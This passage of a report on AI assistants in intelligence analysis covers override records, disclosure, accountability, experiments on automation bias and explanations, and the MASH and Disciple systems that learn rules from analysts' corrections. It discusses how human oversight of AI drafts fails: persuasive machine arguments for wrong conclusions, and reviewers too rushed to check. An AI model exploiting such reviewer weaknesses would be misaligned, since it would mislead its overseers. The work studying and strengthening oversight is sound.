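| barely likely | lacking support |

A drop of two steps would overturn the conclusion. Since nobody has looked up the load limit, she cannot rule out that drop. "Likely" is still her best estimate, but she should have low confidence in it and give the bridge as the reason. She can also use the table to decide what to do next. A call to a railway engineer would probably help more than another photograph of the depot.

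A change counts as small if the available evidence doesn't exclude it. Almost any conclusion fails if the analyst assumes that the key photograph is a forgery, but this doesn't make the conclusion fragile if she has good grounds to think the photograph is genuine. The verbal scale can also exaggerate a change. A drop from 56 to 54 percent, for example, changes the wording from "likely" to "barely likely".

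An analyst who changes only one item at a time can miss a weakness in the argument. Lowering the source's credibility had an effect only when the photograph was also weak. The analyst should test items together if they support the same sub-hypothesis, especially if a single cause could undermine them all. For instance, a Varenian deception could explain both the flatcars and the rumor about leave.

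### How much to leave to the machine

Agencies can divide the work between analyst and assistant in several ways. Under full analyst control, the analyst chooses the hypotheses, rates the evidence and builds the argument, and the assistant does the calculations. Under shared control, the assistant proposes each part, and the analyst accepts, changes or rejects it before the assistant builds on it. Under supervised autonomy, the assistant finishes the assessment and a person reviews it.

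Full control saves the least time and doesn't correct the analyst's own blind spots, but she knows why every item is in the argument. Shared control lets her stop a bad assumption early, but if she sees the machine's list of hypotheses first, she may never think of the repair factory. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) warn of this kind of anchoring in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study for the Alan Turing Institute in London. In their example, an early AI-derived report of an imminent attack keeps shaping decision-makers' view of the threat after human analysts have found a lower risk.

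Supervised autonomy is the fastest approach, and it relies most on the review. A reviewer who receives a finished assessment has to break the argument into its parts to find what the analyst in the Varenian case found piece by piece.

Practitioners writing about the intelligence cycle in The Cipher Brief favor shared control, in which the system sorts and flags material and the analyst accepts it, challenges it or supplies missing context. They leave the judgment to people because they don't trust a model's account of its own reasoning. They also admit that their approach doesn't yet have a long track record.

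How analysts use a system matters more than what its designers call it. If an analyst accepts forty proposals at the end of the day without examining each one, the office is using supervised autonomy, even if nobody chose to.

### What analysts did with SmartBook's drafts

In *SMARTBOOK*, Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked ten intelligence analysts what they wanted from a drafting tool, built one, and let them try it. SmartBook uses news articles to write situation reports, which describe the state of a crisis. It groups the articles by event, and a language model writes questions about each event. Smaller models then pick the five most relevant passages for each question, and the language model summarizes them with citations. The team used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than today's models, so the error rates are out of date, but the findings about what analysts want are probably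 less so.

All ten came from the military and had one to ten years' experience writing intelligence reports. Four wanted substantial control over everything from the choice of sources to the shape of the narrative. The other six preferred a hands-off role because situation reports follow standard procedures. They compared this role to reviewing a junior colleague's work. Eight of the ten judged AI much as they would judge a person, by whether it was dependable, made its reasoning clear and used verifiable facts. The comparison with a junior colleague is limited, because a junior analyst can usually explain how she arrived at a sentence.

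The analysts then explored SmartBook's reports on the war in Ukraine. All of them thought it would help analysts write such reports, and eight considered its information accurate and reliable. Three saw no need for further research before trusting it, but three others did. They checked its sources thoroughly at first, but less as they got used to it. Reddy and colleagues compare this to growing trust in a human analyst. The comparison is less reassuring given their own test of the citations, in which an automated checker found that the cited passages fully supported only about 69 percent of sentences. Newer systems still had trouble with citations in the 2025 competition described earlier.

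In a separate study, one expert analyst edited 94 of the summaries until they met professional standards. The expert left 15 percent of them untouched and mostly added material to the rest, with insertions at 49.6 percent and deletions at 2.3 percent. To a summary about Russia's "kamikaze" drones, for example, the expert added that the drones are cheap and hover before they strike, and that some observers thought Moscow might be running low on long-range missiles. The expert judged more than half of the summaries incomplete and found inaccurate information in 18.6 percent.

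Reddy and colleagues take the small amount of deleted text as a sign that the drafts are a valuable foundation. The expert could certainly build on them, but the amount of deleted text is a poor measure of how wrong a draft was. Changing "will" to "may" can reverse the advice to a policymaker, yet it deletes only one word. An editor may also keep a sentence from a draft that she would never have written herself. The expert had to repair every summary, so the study doesn't show how many an analyst would have rejected. It also had only one editor, and reviewers often disagree about the quality of the same report.

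### What an override record should contain

A useful record of an override contains the machine's version, the evidence, the change, the reason and the author. For the flatcars, it might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Machine's version | Draft of 4 June, with the model's version number. Relevance of the photograph: more than likely |
| Evidence | Photographs of the same siding from the last four summers |
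| Change | Relevance lowered to barely likely. Conclusion fell from likely to lacking support |
| Reason | The railway stores empty flatcars there most summers, so their presence is weak evidence of a move |
| Author | The analyst's name, with the date and time |

If the log contains only the words "photograph rejected", the reviewer can't tell whether the analyst thought the picture was forged, considered it irrelevant or disliked the sentence about it. A forgery would cast doubt on other pictures from the same supplier. If the flatcars were just in routine storage, only the inference about the brigade would be affected. Clumsy wording would affect neither the other pictures nor the inference. Developers who want the assistant to learn from overrides have the same problem.

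The record must also stay with the assessment as it passes from one person to the next. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Suitor lists what should stay attached, including the customer's original question, the limitations of the sources, earlier judgments, and what the AI proposed and the analyst accepted or rejected. His company promotes AI for intelligence work and so has a commercial interest. He points out that an analyst who pastes the body of a report into an AI tool knows what she left out, but the reviewer doesn't.

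The practitioners in The Cipher Brief add that nobody should revise a recorded judgment. Any correction should be a new entry, with the original left in place. This lets an agency score analysts on what they first said instead of a version softened by hindsight, and trace a wrong judgment to a particular rating. The practitioners caution that keeping such records doesn't by itself make analysts more accurate.

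The article in the CIA's journal that warned about convincing but wrong hypotheses also proposes ways to keep records. It would require authors to separate AI contributions from human ones and describe their prompts. Agencies would keep audit logs and hold after-action reviews to find out when AI-derived judgments had led to mistakes. Describing the prompts is a good idea because a reviewer who saw "I'm fairly sure Varenia will march" would know to distrust the figure that followed. Separating the contributions is harder. If an analyst has rewritten a machine's sentence three times, or written her own after reading the machine's argument, neither "AI" nor "human" is an accurate label. A log of successive versions works better because it records who changed what without requiring anyone to decide who thought of it.

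Analysts who must explain every edit, even to punctuation, will get used to entering "style" and soon give the same reason for changes that matter. An agency could instead log small edits automatically and require a written reason only when someone changes the evidence, a rating, an assumption or the conclusion.

### Telling the decision-maker

A policymaker needs far less detail than a reviewer, and may not need to hear about the machine at all. Hughes and colleagues studied this for two British bodies, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Between June 2023 and January 2024 they ran interviews and focus groups with 30 people and an exercise with 16 senior officials. Participants generally agreed that a finished assessment usually need only state that AI was used.

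Even that statement is sometimes unnecessary. If AI only helped to corroborate a source, mentioning it may burden the reader, and a detailed description of a tool can lead people to give it too much weight. In other cases, an error in the AI's output could invalidate the whole assessment. Hughes and colleagues want official guidance on the threshold for disclosure. One way to set it is what-if analysis, in which the analyst removes the machine's contribution, or supposes it is wrong, and checks whether the conclusion changes. In the Varenian case, a machine translation of the notice about the depot's open day might fall below the threshold, while a machine's rating of the flatcars would be above it. American agencies have less discretion on paper, because ODNI's directive on AI already requires a notice when AI has substantially influenced the data, subject to broad exceptions.

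The exercise put the 16 officials in a fictional election-security crisis and gave them outputs from an invented classification system. They examined these outputs far more closely than they usually would other intelligence. They were more willing to believe that AI could detect an event than that it could determine the cause, and all of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret. One admitted knowing too little about AI to decide with confidence. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, and the others dropped out of parts of it. The participants knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious than they would be at work.

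By contrast, two members of Canadian government boards who tried SmartBook in a study by Reddy and colleagues recognized that transparent sourcing was important but cared more about getting information quickly and in the right format. Two people reading news summaries are weak evidence against sixteen in a simulated crisis, but the difference suggests that readers demand more assurance when they have to act on what they read.

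Hughes and colleagues recommend giving information in layers. The assessment should be clear to a reader with no technical knowledge, and an annex should describe the system's performance and limitations for anyone who asks. Analysts would reduce the technical measurements to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine these into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help them choose the ordinary terms for likelihood and confidence. A single rating is easy to use, but a model that is usually excellent and occasionally terrible could receive the same rating as one that is always mediocre. The annex should therefore report the two figures separately.

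### Whose name goes on it?

Hughes and colleagues hold that analysts remain responsible for the assessments they produce, which includes evaluating the AI's error rates and allowing for its limitations. For this reason, they would spare decision-makers the details. American policy also makes people answerable for analysis derived from AI, and McMahon would go further and require analysts to exercise independent judgment.

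Without a named analyst, the vendor can blame the data, the developer can blame the prompt, and the policymaker has nobody to question. An analyst who expects to face that policymaker also has a strong motive to read the sources. The check has to happen inside the agency. If policymakers delegate the sense-making, as Martin puts it, they can hardly be expected to discover that the flatcars are always there.

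The objection is that a signature is worth little if the person signing could not have found the error. Green (2022), in the 2021 version of *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 40 policies that require such oversight. He concluded that they rest on an untested assumption, because the evidence suggests that people are unable to provide the oversight the policies ask for. He was writing about government algorithms in general, so his conclusion doesn't settle what a trained analyst can do with an intelligence assessment. But he also said, in remarks that appear in Hindi (2025), *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, and this difficulty is at least as serious in an intelligence office.

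A reviewer who must approve fifty drafts in an eight-hour day has less than ten minutes for each, and even the short paragraph on Varenia examined earlier cited four documents. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that checking AI outputs by hand could take as much time as the AI saves. An agency that introduces the assistant to save time will be tempted to spend less time on checking.

In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst in the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. A reviewer could sign hastily for months without a visible failure, and her managers might conclude that ten minutes is enough for a review.

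The objection is a good reason to change the conditions for signing, but not to drop the signature, because removing the name would not give anyone more time. A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for an assessment if she has access to the sources, enough time to check them and the authority to refuse to sign. If a manager sets a quota that makes checking impossible, the manager should be held responsible. Hughes and colleagues also propose a formal accreditation program for AI systems, in which each organization tests whether a system suits a particular problem. This would relieve individual analysts of a technical evaluation that few of them are equipped to do.

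The signature could also be more specific. A reviewer might sign a statement that she opened the photograph and the source's report, checked the date of the exercise, and did not verify the bridge's load limit. A policymaker reading it would know what her approval covered, and anyone investigating a later failure would know where to start.

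## Do explanations help people catch wrong conclusions?

In experiments, showing people a machine's reasons has often made them more willing to accept its answer, whether or not it was right. The reasons have helped mainly when people could use them to check the answer quickly. Developers hope that explanations will help reviewers spot wrong conclusions, and review protects policymakers only if reviewers refuse to sign off on those conclusions.

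The participants in these experiments were students, online workers, members of the public and military cadets, not working intelligence analysts. Analysts have more training and more at stake, and they may spend hours on a judgment that took participants seconds, so the percentages below may not apply to them.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. An analyst who accepts everything passes on 20 errors. A more careful colleague accepts 90 percent of the right answers (72) and 30 percent of the wrong ones (6), so she passes on 6 errors among 78 accepted answers.

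A year later her acceptance rate has risen from 78 to 86 percent. She may have learned to recognize the eight right answers she used to reject, or the developers may have improved the prose so that she now accepts eight more wrong ones.

| Analyst | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance rate | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
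| Careful colleague | 72 | 6 | 78% | 8% |
| Colleague, now better at recognizing right answers | 80 | 6 | 86% | 7% |
| Colleague, now persuaded by better prose | 72 | 14 | 86% | 16% |

The last two cases both appear as 86 percent in the usage log, so someone has to find out which answers were right to tell them apart.

The result also depends on how the careful colleague replaces the 22 answers she rejects, 8 of which were right. On yes-or-no questions, she can reverse the machine's answers and get 14 of the 22 right, for a total of 86 out of 100. If a question has several possible answers, she can know that the machine is wrong without knowing which answer is right. She must then get more than 8 of the 22 right by herself to do better than accepting everything.

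### When is reliance appropriate?

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when a person accepts a machine's right answers and rejects its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, points out that automation bias can also lead people to miss a problem the machine didn't flag. An analyst who accepts the draft's claim that the flatcars are for the brigade's tanks makes an error of commission. If she never looks up the summer exercise because the draft doesn't mention it, she makes an error of omission. Most of the experiments below measure only errors of commission.

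Reliance is usually judged by whether the answer turned out to be right, which works badly for forecasts. If an assistant's 70 percent forecasts are perfectly calibrated, three in ten of the events still won't happen, and an analyst who accepted those forecasts did nothing wrong. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls judging by outcome "outcome-graded" reliance and distinguishes it from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the person had good reason to expect the machine to do better than she would. In their example, a person is right 60 percent of the time and a machine is right 99.999 percent of the time. If she is unsure and follows the machine when it happens to be wrong, the outcome standard counts her choice as a mistake, even though it was the sensible one.

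The strategy standard is fairer to analysts but requires more information. To apply it to the Varenia draft, an agency must know how often the assistant and the analyst have each been right on similar questions, and few questions about troop movements are closely alike.

### Explanations that win agreement

Many early studies found that people who saw a machine's answer and its reasons did better than people working alone, but this doesn't establish that explanations help people catch wrong conclusions. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were 51 percent accurate alone and 75 percent accurate with the machine's help, while the machine alone was 87 percent accurate. People would have scored higher by always accepting the machine's answer, so an explanation could have raised their scores just by persuading them to agree.

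Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing questions on which people and the machine were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the machine's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations highlighted influential words or a persuasive passage in the reviews, and gave a short written argument for the logic questions.

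On beer reviews, people working alone were 82 percent accurate and the machine was 84 percent accurate. People who saw the machine's answer and confidence were 89 percent accurate. People who also saw an explanation of the answer were 88 percent accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. In the other two tasks, people also benefited from the machine's help, but explanations added no clear further benefit.

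The averages combine two opposite effects, because explanations often raised accuracy when the machine was right and lowered it when the machine was wrong. The drop occurred on beer reviews and logic questions. On book reviews, explaining the machine's answer improved accuracy on its mistakes by 5 percent. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could spot those mistakes unaided and so learned to rely on the machine less.

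For the logic questions, the researchers wrote the explanations from a test-preparation book, arguing for wrong answers in the same tone as for right ones. This part of the experiment most resembles using a modern language model, which can write a competent case for almost any conclusion. In one version, people saw an argument for the AI's answer and, when the AI was unsure, an argument for its second choice as well. Of these people, 63 percent said the AI had helped them, compared with 45 percent of those who saw only its confidence, but the group that saw arguments was not significantly more accurate.

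The workers in this study learned after every question whether they had been right. An analyst may wait months to find out, or never find out, so she has less chance to notice that good arguments have led her to wrong conclusions. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on people using language models for knowledge work, in which fluent help produced a strong sense of understanding but the least learning.

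### When checking is cheap

Explanations can sometimes reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from being right. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will skip it and accept the answer.

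In five experiments, 731 online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted wrong suggestions less often with the path. Checking a highlighted path for crossed walls is much quicker than solving a maze of that size. The benefit disappeared when people got the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves.

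Another version turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. This result is encouraging but a little artificial, because software that can detect when a path crosses a wall could discard the suggestion itself.

In all of these explanations, a wrong answer came with a visible flaw, but a reviewer can't count on that. A language model's argument that a brigade will leave its depot, for example, may contain only accurate facts and plausible reasoning even if the forecast is wrong.

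Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, which fits both sets of results. The explanation need not reflect how the machine reached its answer, since an argument written afterward can still point to something the person can check. A faithful list of the numbers inside a model, however, may be no help in judging whether its answer is right.

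Fok and Weld support the rule with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanations did not make the answer easy to verify, and none of the 24 showed that explanations helped people and machine together do better than either alone. The combination did do better in three of the 24, but the machine's answer and confidence were enough without an explanation. In the remaining five results, the explanations made verification possible, and the combination did better every time. The pattern is strong, but they decided for themselves which explanations made verification possible, and someone who didn't know the results might have sorted a few differently.

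Even a bad assistant can be useful if its answers are easy to verify. In another of their examples, a person who is right 80 percent of the time on her own works with a machine that is right 10 percent of the time. She recognizes its right answers at once and solves the other questions herself, so together they are right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent of the time. If she can't recognize its right answers, a machine this inaccurate can only mislead her or waste her time.

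### Checking a forecast that nobody can look up

Nobody can verify on 4 June that a brigade will move by the end of the month. Fok and Weld acknowledge that some outcomes depend on things neither the person nor the machine can see, and that no explanation can remove this uncertainty. They also draw on older research into how groups solve problems, in which a member who has solved a math puzzle can demonstrate the answer to the others, which nobody can do for a matter of judgment.

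But a reviewer can verify parts of the argument for a forecast. In the Varenia draft, she can look up the date of the summer exercise and the source's wording about leave. An explanation that links to the right page of the calendar and shows the year helps in the same way as the highlighted path, because she can check the date without searching for it. No document can settle the claim that the flatcars make a move "more than likely."

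Checking the facts can show that an argument is broken, but not that its conclusion is right. If the calendar is last year's, for example, the argument fails, although the brigade may still move. A careful reviewer who has just confirmed four facts may feel that she has confirmed the forecast as well, when she knows only that the argument starts from true statements. The verifiability argument therefore implies that explanations should help her catch factual mistakes much more than mistakes of judgment, and that a well-sourced draft with a bad judgment could be especially hard to reject.

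Fok and Weld also describe a maze with three exits, where a person must decide which exit is closest. They expect that showing the path to the recommended exit would help little, because the person would still have to find the other two paths and compare them. Showing the shortest path to every exit should help. They hadn't tested this, but the same reasoning applies to assessments that compare hypotheses. Even a detailed argument for the border move doesn't show that it is more likely than the summer exercise or a quiet month in the depot, so the reviewer needs the best case for each, built from the same evidence.

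### Are people in uniform more careful?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to national security. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Each person saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds for each. After answering, most received advice labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

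In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people most prone to automation bias. But their measure, like an acceptance rate, combines changes after right advice with changes after wrong advice. It shows who was easiest to sway, and some of those people's changes may have corrected their own mistakes.

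A later experiment measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to it about 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group about 18.2 percent. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI and success in the practice rounds.

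Cadets are future officers, so this study is more relevant to an intelligence agency than one of online workers. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap between the cadets and the public, but they can't show it, because the academy also selects its students and the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots were widely used.

One finding from Kahn and colleagues looks less reassuring than they suggest. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it said the adviser was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favor, and it would be sensible outside the laboratory. In the experiment, however, the advice was right or wrong at random, so the cadets were responding to a claim of reliability that had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

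The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 or 45 percent of trials. For the cadets, that was 229 "rejections" in 516 trials. The advice was right in roughly half of those trials, or about 258, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes trials where cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

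### Rejecting good advice

Under-reliance is also a problem. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's refusal to use a forecasting formula after learning that it makes mistakes, even if its mistakes are fewer or smaller than their own. In their earlier work, people abandoned a formula after seeing it make mistakes, including some who had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

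Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could change its forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how well high-school students had scored on a math test, and earned more for better predictions. They could use a statistical model, which the researchers truthfully told them was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 percent chose the model, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points.

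The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 online workers, 47 percent chose to use the model when they couldn't change it, compared with 71, 71 and 68 percent when they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 or 2 points. People apparently wanted some say in the result, but didn't need much.

Accuracy also improved, because more of the people who could make changes used the model, and its forecasts were generally better than their own. They weren't better forecasters themselves. If the model's forecasts were worse than theirs, the same freedom to make changes would reduce accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office's analysts miss by 20 points on average and an assistant misses by 15. If the share of analysts who use the assistant rises from 32 to 76 percent, the office's average error falls from 18.4 to 16.2 points. If the assistant misses by 25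 points, the same rise in use increases the average error from 21.6 to 23.8.

In a third experiment, being able to modify the model's forecasts also made people more likely to think that the model was better at forecasting than they were. The model was the same for everyone, so trust rose without the model becoming more trustworthy. An agency should keep this in mind when it gives analysts an override button. The button lets analysts correct real errors, but one that changed almost nothing might create nearly as much goodwill.

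### What reduces errors, and what it costs

One way to reduce over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Researchers call such methods cognitive forcing because they make people think when they might otherwise just agree. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which cognitive forcing led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. The people in that study also did best with the versions of the tool that they liked and trusted least, so an office that let its analysts vote on a version might pick a less effective one.

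Fok and Weld note that cognitive forcing slows people down, takes more effort or leaves them less satisfied, but they give no figures. If a reviewer with fifty drafts to approve in an eight-hour day spent five minutes forming an independent judgment before opening each one, those judgments would take more than four hours. An agency could reserve the method for drafts that might change a decision.

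Showing people the case against the machine's answer has had weaker results. Bansal and colleagues tried explaining the machine's two leading answers, and also tried giving the opposing case only when the machine's confidence was low. People agreed less with the low-confidence answers, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Fok and Weld mention a stronger variant, in which the machine presents evidence for and against each option and makes no recommendation. They say only that this may help, and it would leave the analyst with more of the work.

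Showing the machine's uncertainty looks more promising. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw only an answer and a confidence score beat both unaided people and the machine on all three tasks. Nobody saw the answers without the scores, so the study doesn't show how much the scores contributed. But the scores were informative. Of the 50 beer reviews, the 25 with the lowest confidence contained 7 of the machine's 8 mistakes, so checking only those would have halved the work and left only one mistake unchecked. The same was true of the book reviews.

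That worked because the researchers had first corrected the scores using reviews whose answers they knew. The uncorrected scores predicted the machine's errors poorly. An agency has few past forecasts with known outcomes for such a correction, and a figure a language model writes into a draft may be no better than the uncorrected scores.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably. If accepting a draft takes one click and rejecting it requires a form, reviewers will accept some drafts because accepting is easier, not because the drafts are good. The override record described earlier therefore needs to be quick to fill in, or reviewers should have to give a reason for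 accepting a consequential judgment as well as for rejecting one.

When Vasconcelos and colleagues paid people 50 cents for each correctly solved maze instead of 1 cent, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. By contrast, an agency that rewards reviewers for the number of drafts they clear encourages them to skip the check. It could instead give them credit for the errors they catch, as long as it also counts the sound drafts they reject.

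## How does an assistant learn rules from an analyst's corrections?

Suppose an analyst lowers the relevance of the Varenian flatcars because the railway stores them on that siding most summers. The assistant will make the same mistake next June unless it has stored her correction. Somebody also has to decide whether the correction applies to that siding, to all of Varenia, or to empty flatcars anywhere. Rule-based assistants store corrections as readable rules with conditions attached. Assistants built on language models may keep a correction as a written note, or they may be trained on it, which makes tiny changes to billions of numbers in the model.

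### One lesson for MASH

Researchers at George Mason University have worked since the 1990s on a family of programs called Disciple, which an expert teaches much as she would teach an apprentice. She solves an example, explains her steps, and later corrects the program's attempts. The usual alternative is for a programmer to interview the expert and write the rules, which AFCEA's *Intelligent Agents Get Smarter* describes as time-consuming and inefficient.

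MASH, the team's system from 2020, applies this method to surveillance. When a sensor reports something odd, MASH proposes explanations, looks for evidence on each, and rates the explanations with argument networks. It works in a simulated environment, without real sensors. Before its first lesson, it has seven general rules for reasoning about evidence and an ontology, a structured list of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them. At this point the ontology covers only evidence and sensors.

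The lesson concerns an invented country, Bogustan, which is finishing a chemical plant at Tanan. Nobody outside knows what the plant is for, but other countries suspect Bogustan of wanting weapons of mass destruction. In late February 2020 a routine reconnaissance flight detects heat there. An expert analyst shows MASH how to judge whether the plant is producing chemical warfare agents, with some help from a knowledge engineer, a specialist in putting expertise into software. As they work, they add what the case requires to the ontology, such as the plant, the countries involved and the relation "has as enemy" between two actors. The finished analysis contains 44 hypotheses and 29 items of evidence. It has 24 steps that break a hypothesis into simpler ones, and MASH learns one analysis rule from each step.

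In one of these steps, the analyst argues that Bogustan has national security reasons to produce the agents, because it believes it needs them to counter an existential threat from its neighbor Halifaza. She then picks the fact that justifies the step from the ontology, "Bogustan has as enemy Halifaza". From this choice, MASH learns which of the many facts about Bogustan matters here. Tecuci and colleagues point out that a statistical method would have to compare large numbers of good and bad examples to find this out, and that so many examples do not exist for this kind of analysis.

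MASH replaces the names and the date with variables. In plain words, the rule becomes:

> If the question is whether X has national security reasons to produce Y, and X has Z as an enemy, then judge whether X believes it needs Y to counter an existential threat from Z.

The rule also needs an applicability condition that limits what X, Y and Z can be. One example isn't enough to determine those limits, so MASH keeps a cautious condition and a broad one. The cautious condition uses the smallest category that contains the example, so X can be any country. The broad condition uses the largest category that still makes sense. The largest category in the ontology is "object", but only actors can have enemies, so X can be any actor. If the ontology lists armed groups as actors, the rule can apply to them too under the broad condition.

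A rule applied only under its cautious condition makes fewer mistakes than one applied under its broad condition, but it misses some cases where it would be right. As the analyst supplies more examples, MASH moves the two conditions closer together, and they may eventually become the same.

### From Bogustan to Shamland

The analyst next gave MASH a case about another invented country, Shamland, which is building a large plant at Destructville. Other countries suspect that Shamland wants nuclear weapons, and a flight in early March detects heat. This time MASH itself built the analysis of whether Shamland was enriching uranium, using the rules it had learned from the Bogustan case. Enriched uranium is not a chemical warfare agent, so at least some of the rules presumably applied because the Shamland case met their broad conditions.

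The rule about enemies produced the argument that Shamland needs the uranium to counter an existential threat. The analyst judged this incomplete, because Shamland also wants the uranium to dominate another country, Agressia. She explained the correction by pointing to the fact "Shamland seeks political dominance over Agressia".

MASH responded by adding an "except when" condition to the rule, which no longer applies if X seeks political dominance over another actor. The analyst added the missing sub-hypothesis to the Shamland argument, and MASH learned a new rule from the completed step. The old rule still applies to Bogustan because nothing in the lesson describes Bogustan as seeking dominance over anyone.

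Corrections can also widen a rule. Boicu, Tecuci and Marcu, in *Rapid Argumentation Capture from Analysis Reports*, list the changes that an earlier Disciple program could make:

| Analyst's verdict on a step | Ways the program can change the rule |
|---|---|
| Correct | Widen the cautious condition, narrow an exception, or record the case as one where the rule works |
| Incorrect | Narrow the broad condition, widen an exception, add a new exception, or record the case as one where the rule fails |

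The program records an individual case only if it can't find a suitable change to a condition. The record prevents that mistake, but it contains no general reason for the failure, so it helps little with the next case.

### What 20 out of 24 means

MASH applied 20 of the 24 rules from Bogustan correctly to Shamland and 4 incorrectly, including the rule about enemies. It also learned 4 new rules. This is a good result for a single lesson, and the analyst did not have to build the correct steps by hand.

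The result is much weaker as evidence of how well MASH would do on a new question. Even if the 24 rules were independent trials, 20 successes would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 64 to 93 percent for the true success rate. The rules were not independent, because they came from one analyst's treatment of one case, and two of the rules the paper describes in detail rely on the same pair of facts about the Tanan plant. The two scenarios were also very similar, each with a country suspected of weapons ambitions, a new plant of unknown purpose and a heat signal from a routine flight.

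The same expert taught MASH and judged which of its steps were correct, so a rule that copied one of the expert's mistakes would have counted as a success. Bogustan and Shamland are fictional, so no later event could show whether either conclusion was true.

The success rate per rule is also a poor guide to how often a whole analysis will be right. If each of 24 steps independently had an 83 percent chance of being right, only about 1 analysis in 100 would need no correction. At 97 percent per step, roughly half would still need correction. Tecuci and colleagues intend analysts to start in full control and let the system do more as it learns. Judging by these figures, the early stage could last a long time.

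A program can also repeat its teacher's omissions without the teacher noticing. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Bowman, who worked on an early Disciple prototype that listed the strengths and weaknesses of battle plans, said that it "does what you tell it to do", including when the teacher leaves out a step. According to AFCEA, feedback from participants in a military research program showed that the prototype had left out important matters such as surprise. Adding the new material, retraining the prototype and removing inconsistencies took 90 minutes, but somebody had to notice the gap first. The MASH test involved no independent judge who might have noticed such a gap.

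*Shared Model of Sense-making for Human-Machine Collaboration* (Tecuci, 2021) later extended the team's work to a third case, the possible production of stealth fighter aircraft. The case illustrates how an agent can become more competent as an analyst teaches it, but the developers chose the case themselves, so it can't replace a test with unfamiliar cases and outside judges. The Learning Agents Center's *Publications* list, which runs to 2024, has no title after 2021 on teaching an agent to analyze intelligence.

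### The malware experiment

The same method produced CAAPT, a system that investigates possible break-ins to computer networks. In *Integrating Collaborative Cognitive Assistants into Cybersecurity Operations Centers*, Meckl, Tecuci and colleagues cite industry research in which most organizations could investigate fewer than 50 alerts a week, although a large one may receive thousands a day. An assistant that did the routine part of each investigation would be valuable even if it made some mistakes.

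One alert in the example occurs when a computer tries to look up an internet address associated with APT1, a hacking group that the security company Mandiant attributed to a Chinese army unit. The assistant proposes that the connection is part of an APT1 break-in. It also considers innocent explanations, such as a security researcher looking up the address or a trusted program doing so automatically. It then divides the break-in hypothesis into smaller questions, such as whether the address was active at the time and which program made the connection, and runs searches to answer them.

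Experts teach CAAPT the same way they teach MASH. Each rule starts as a generalization of one example and its explanation, and the expert refines the rule by criticizing how the system uses it.

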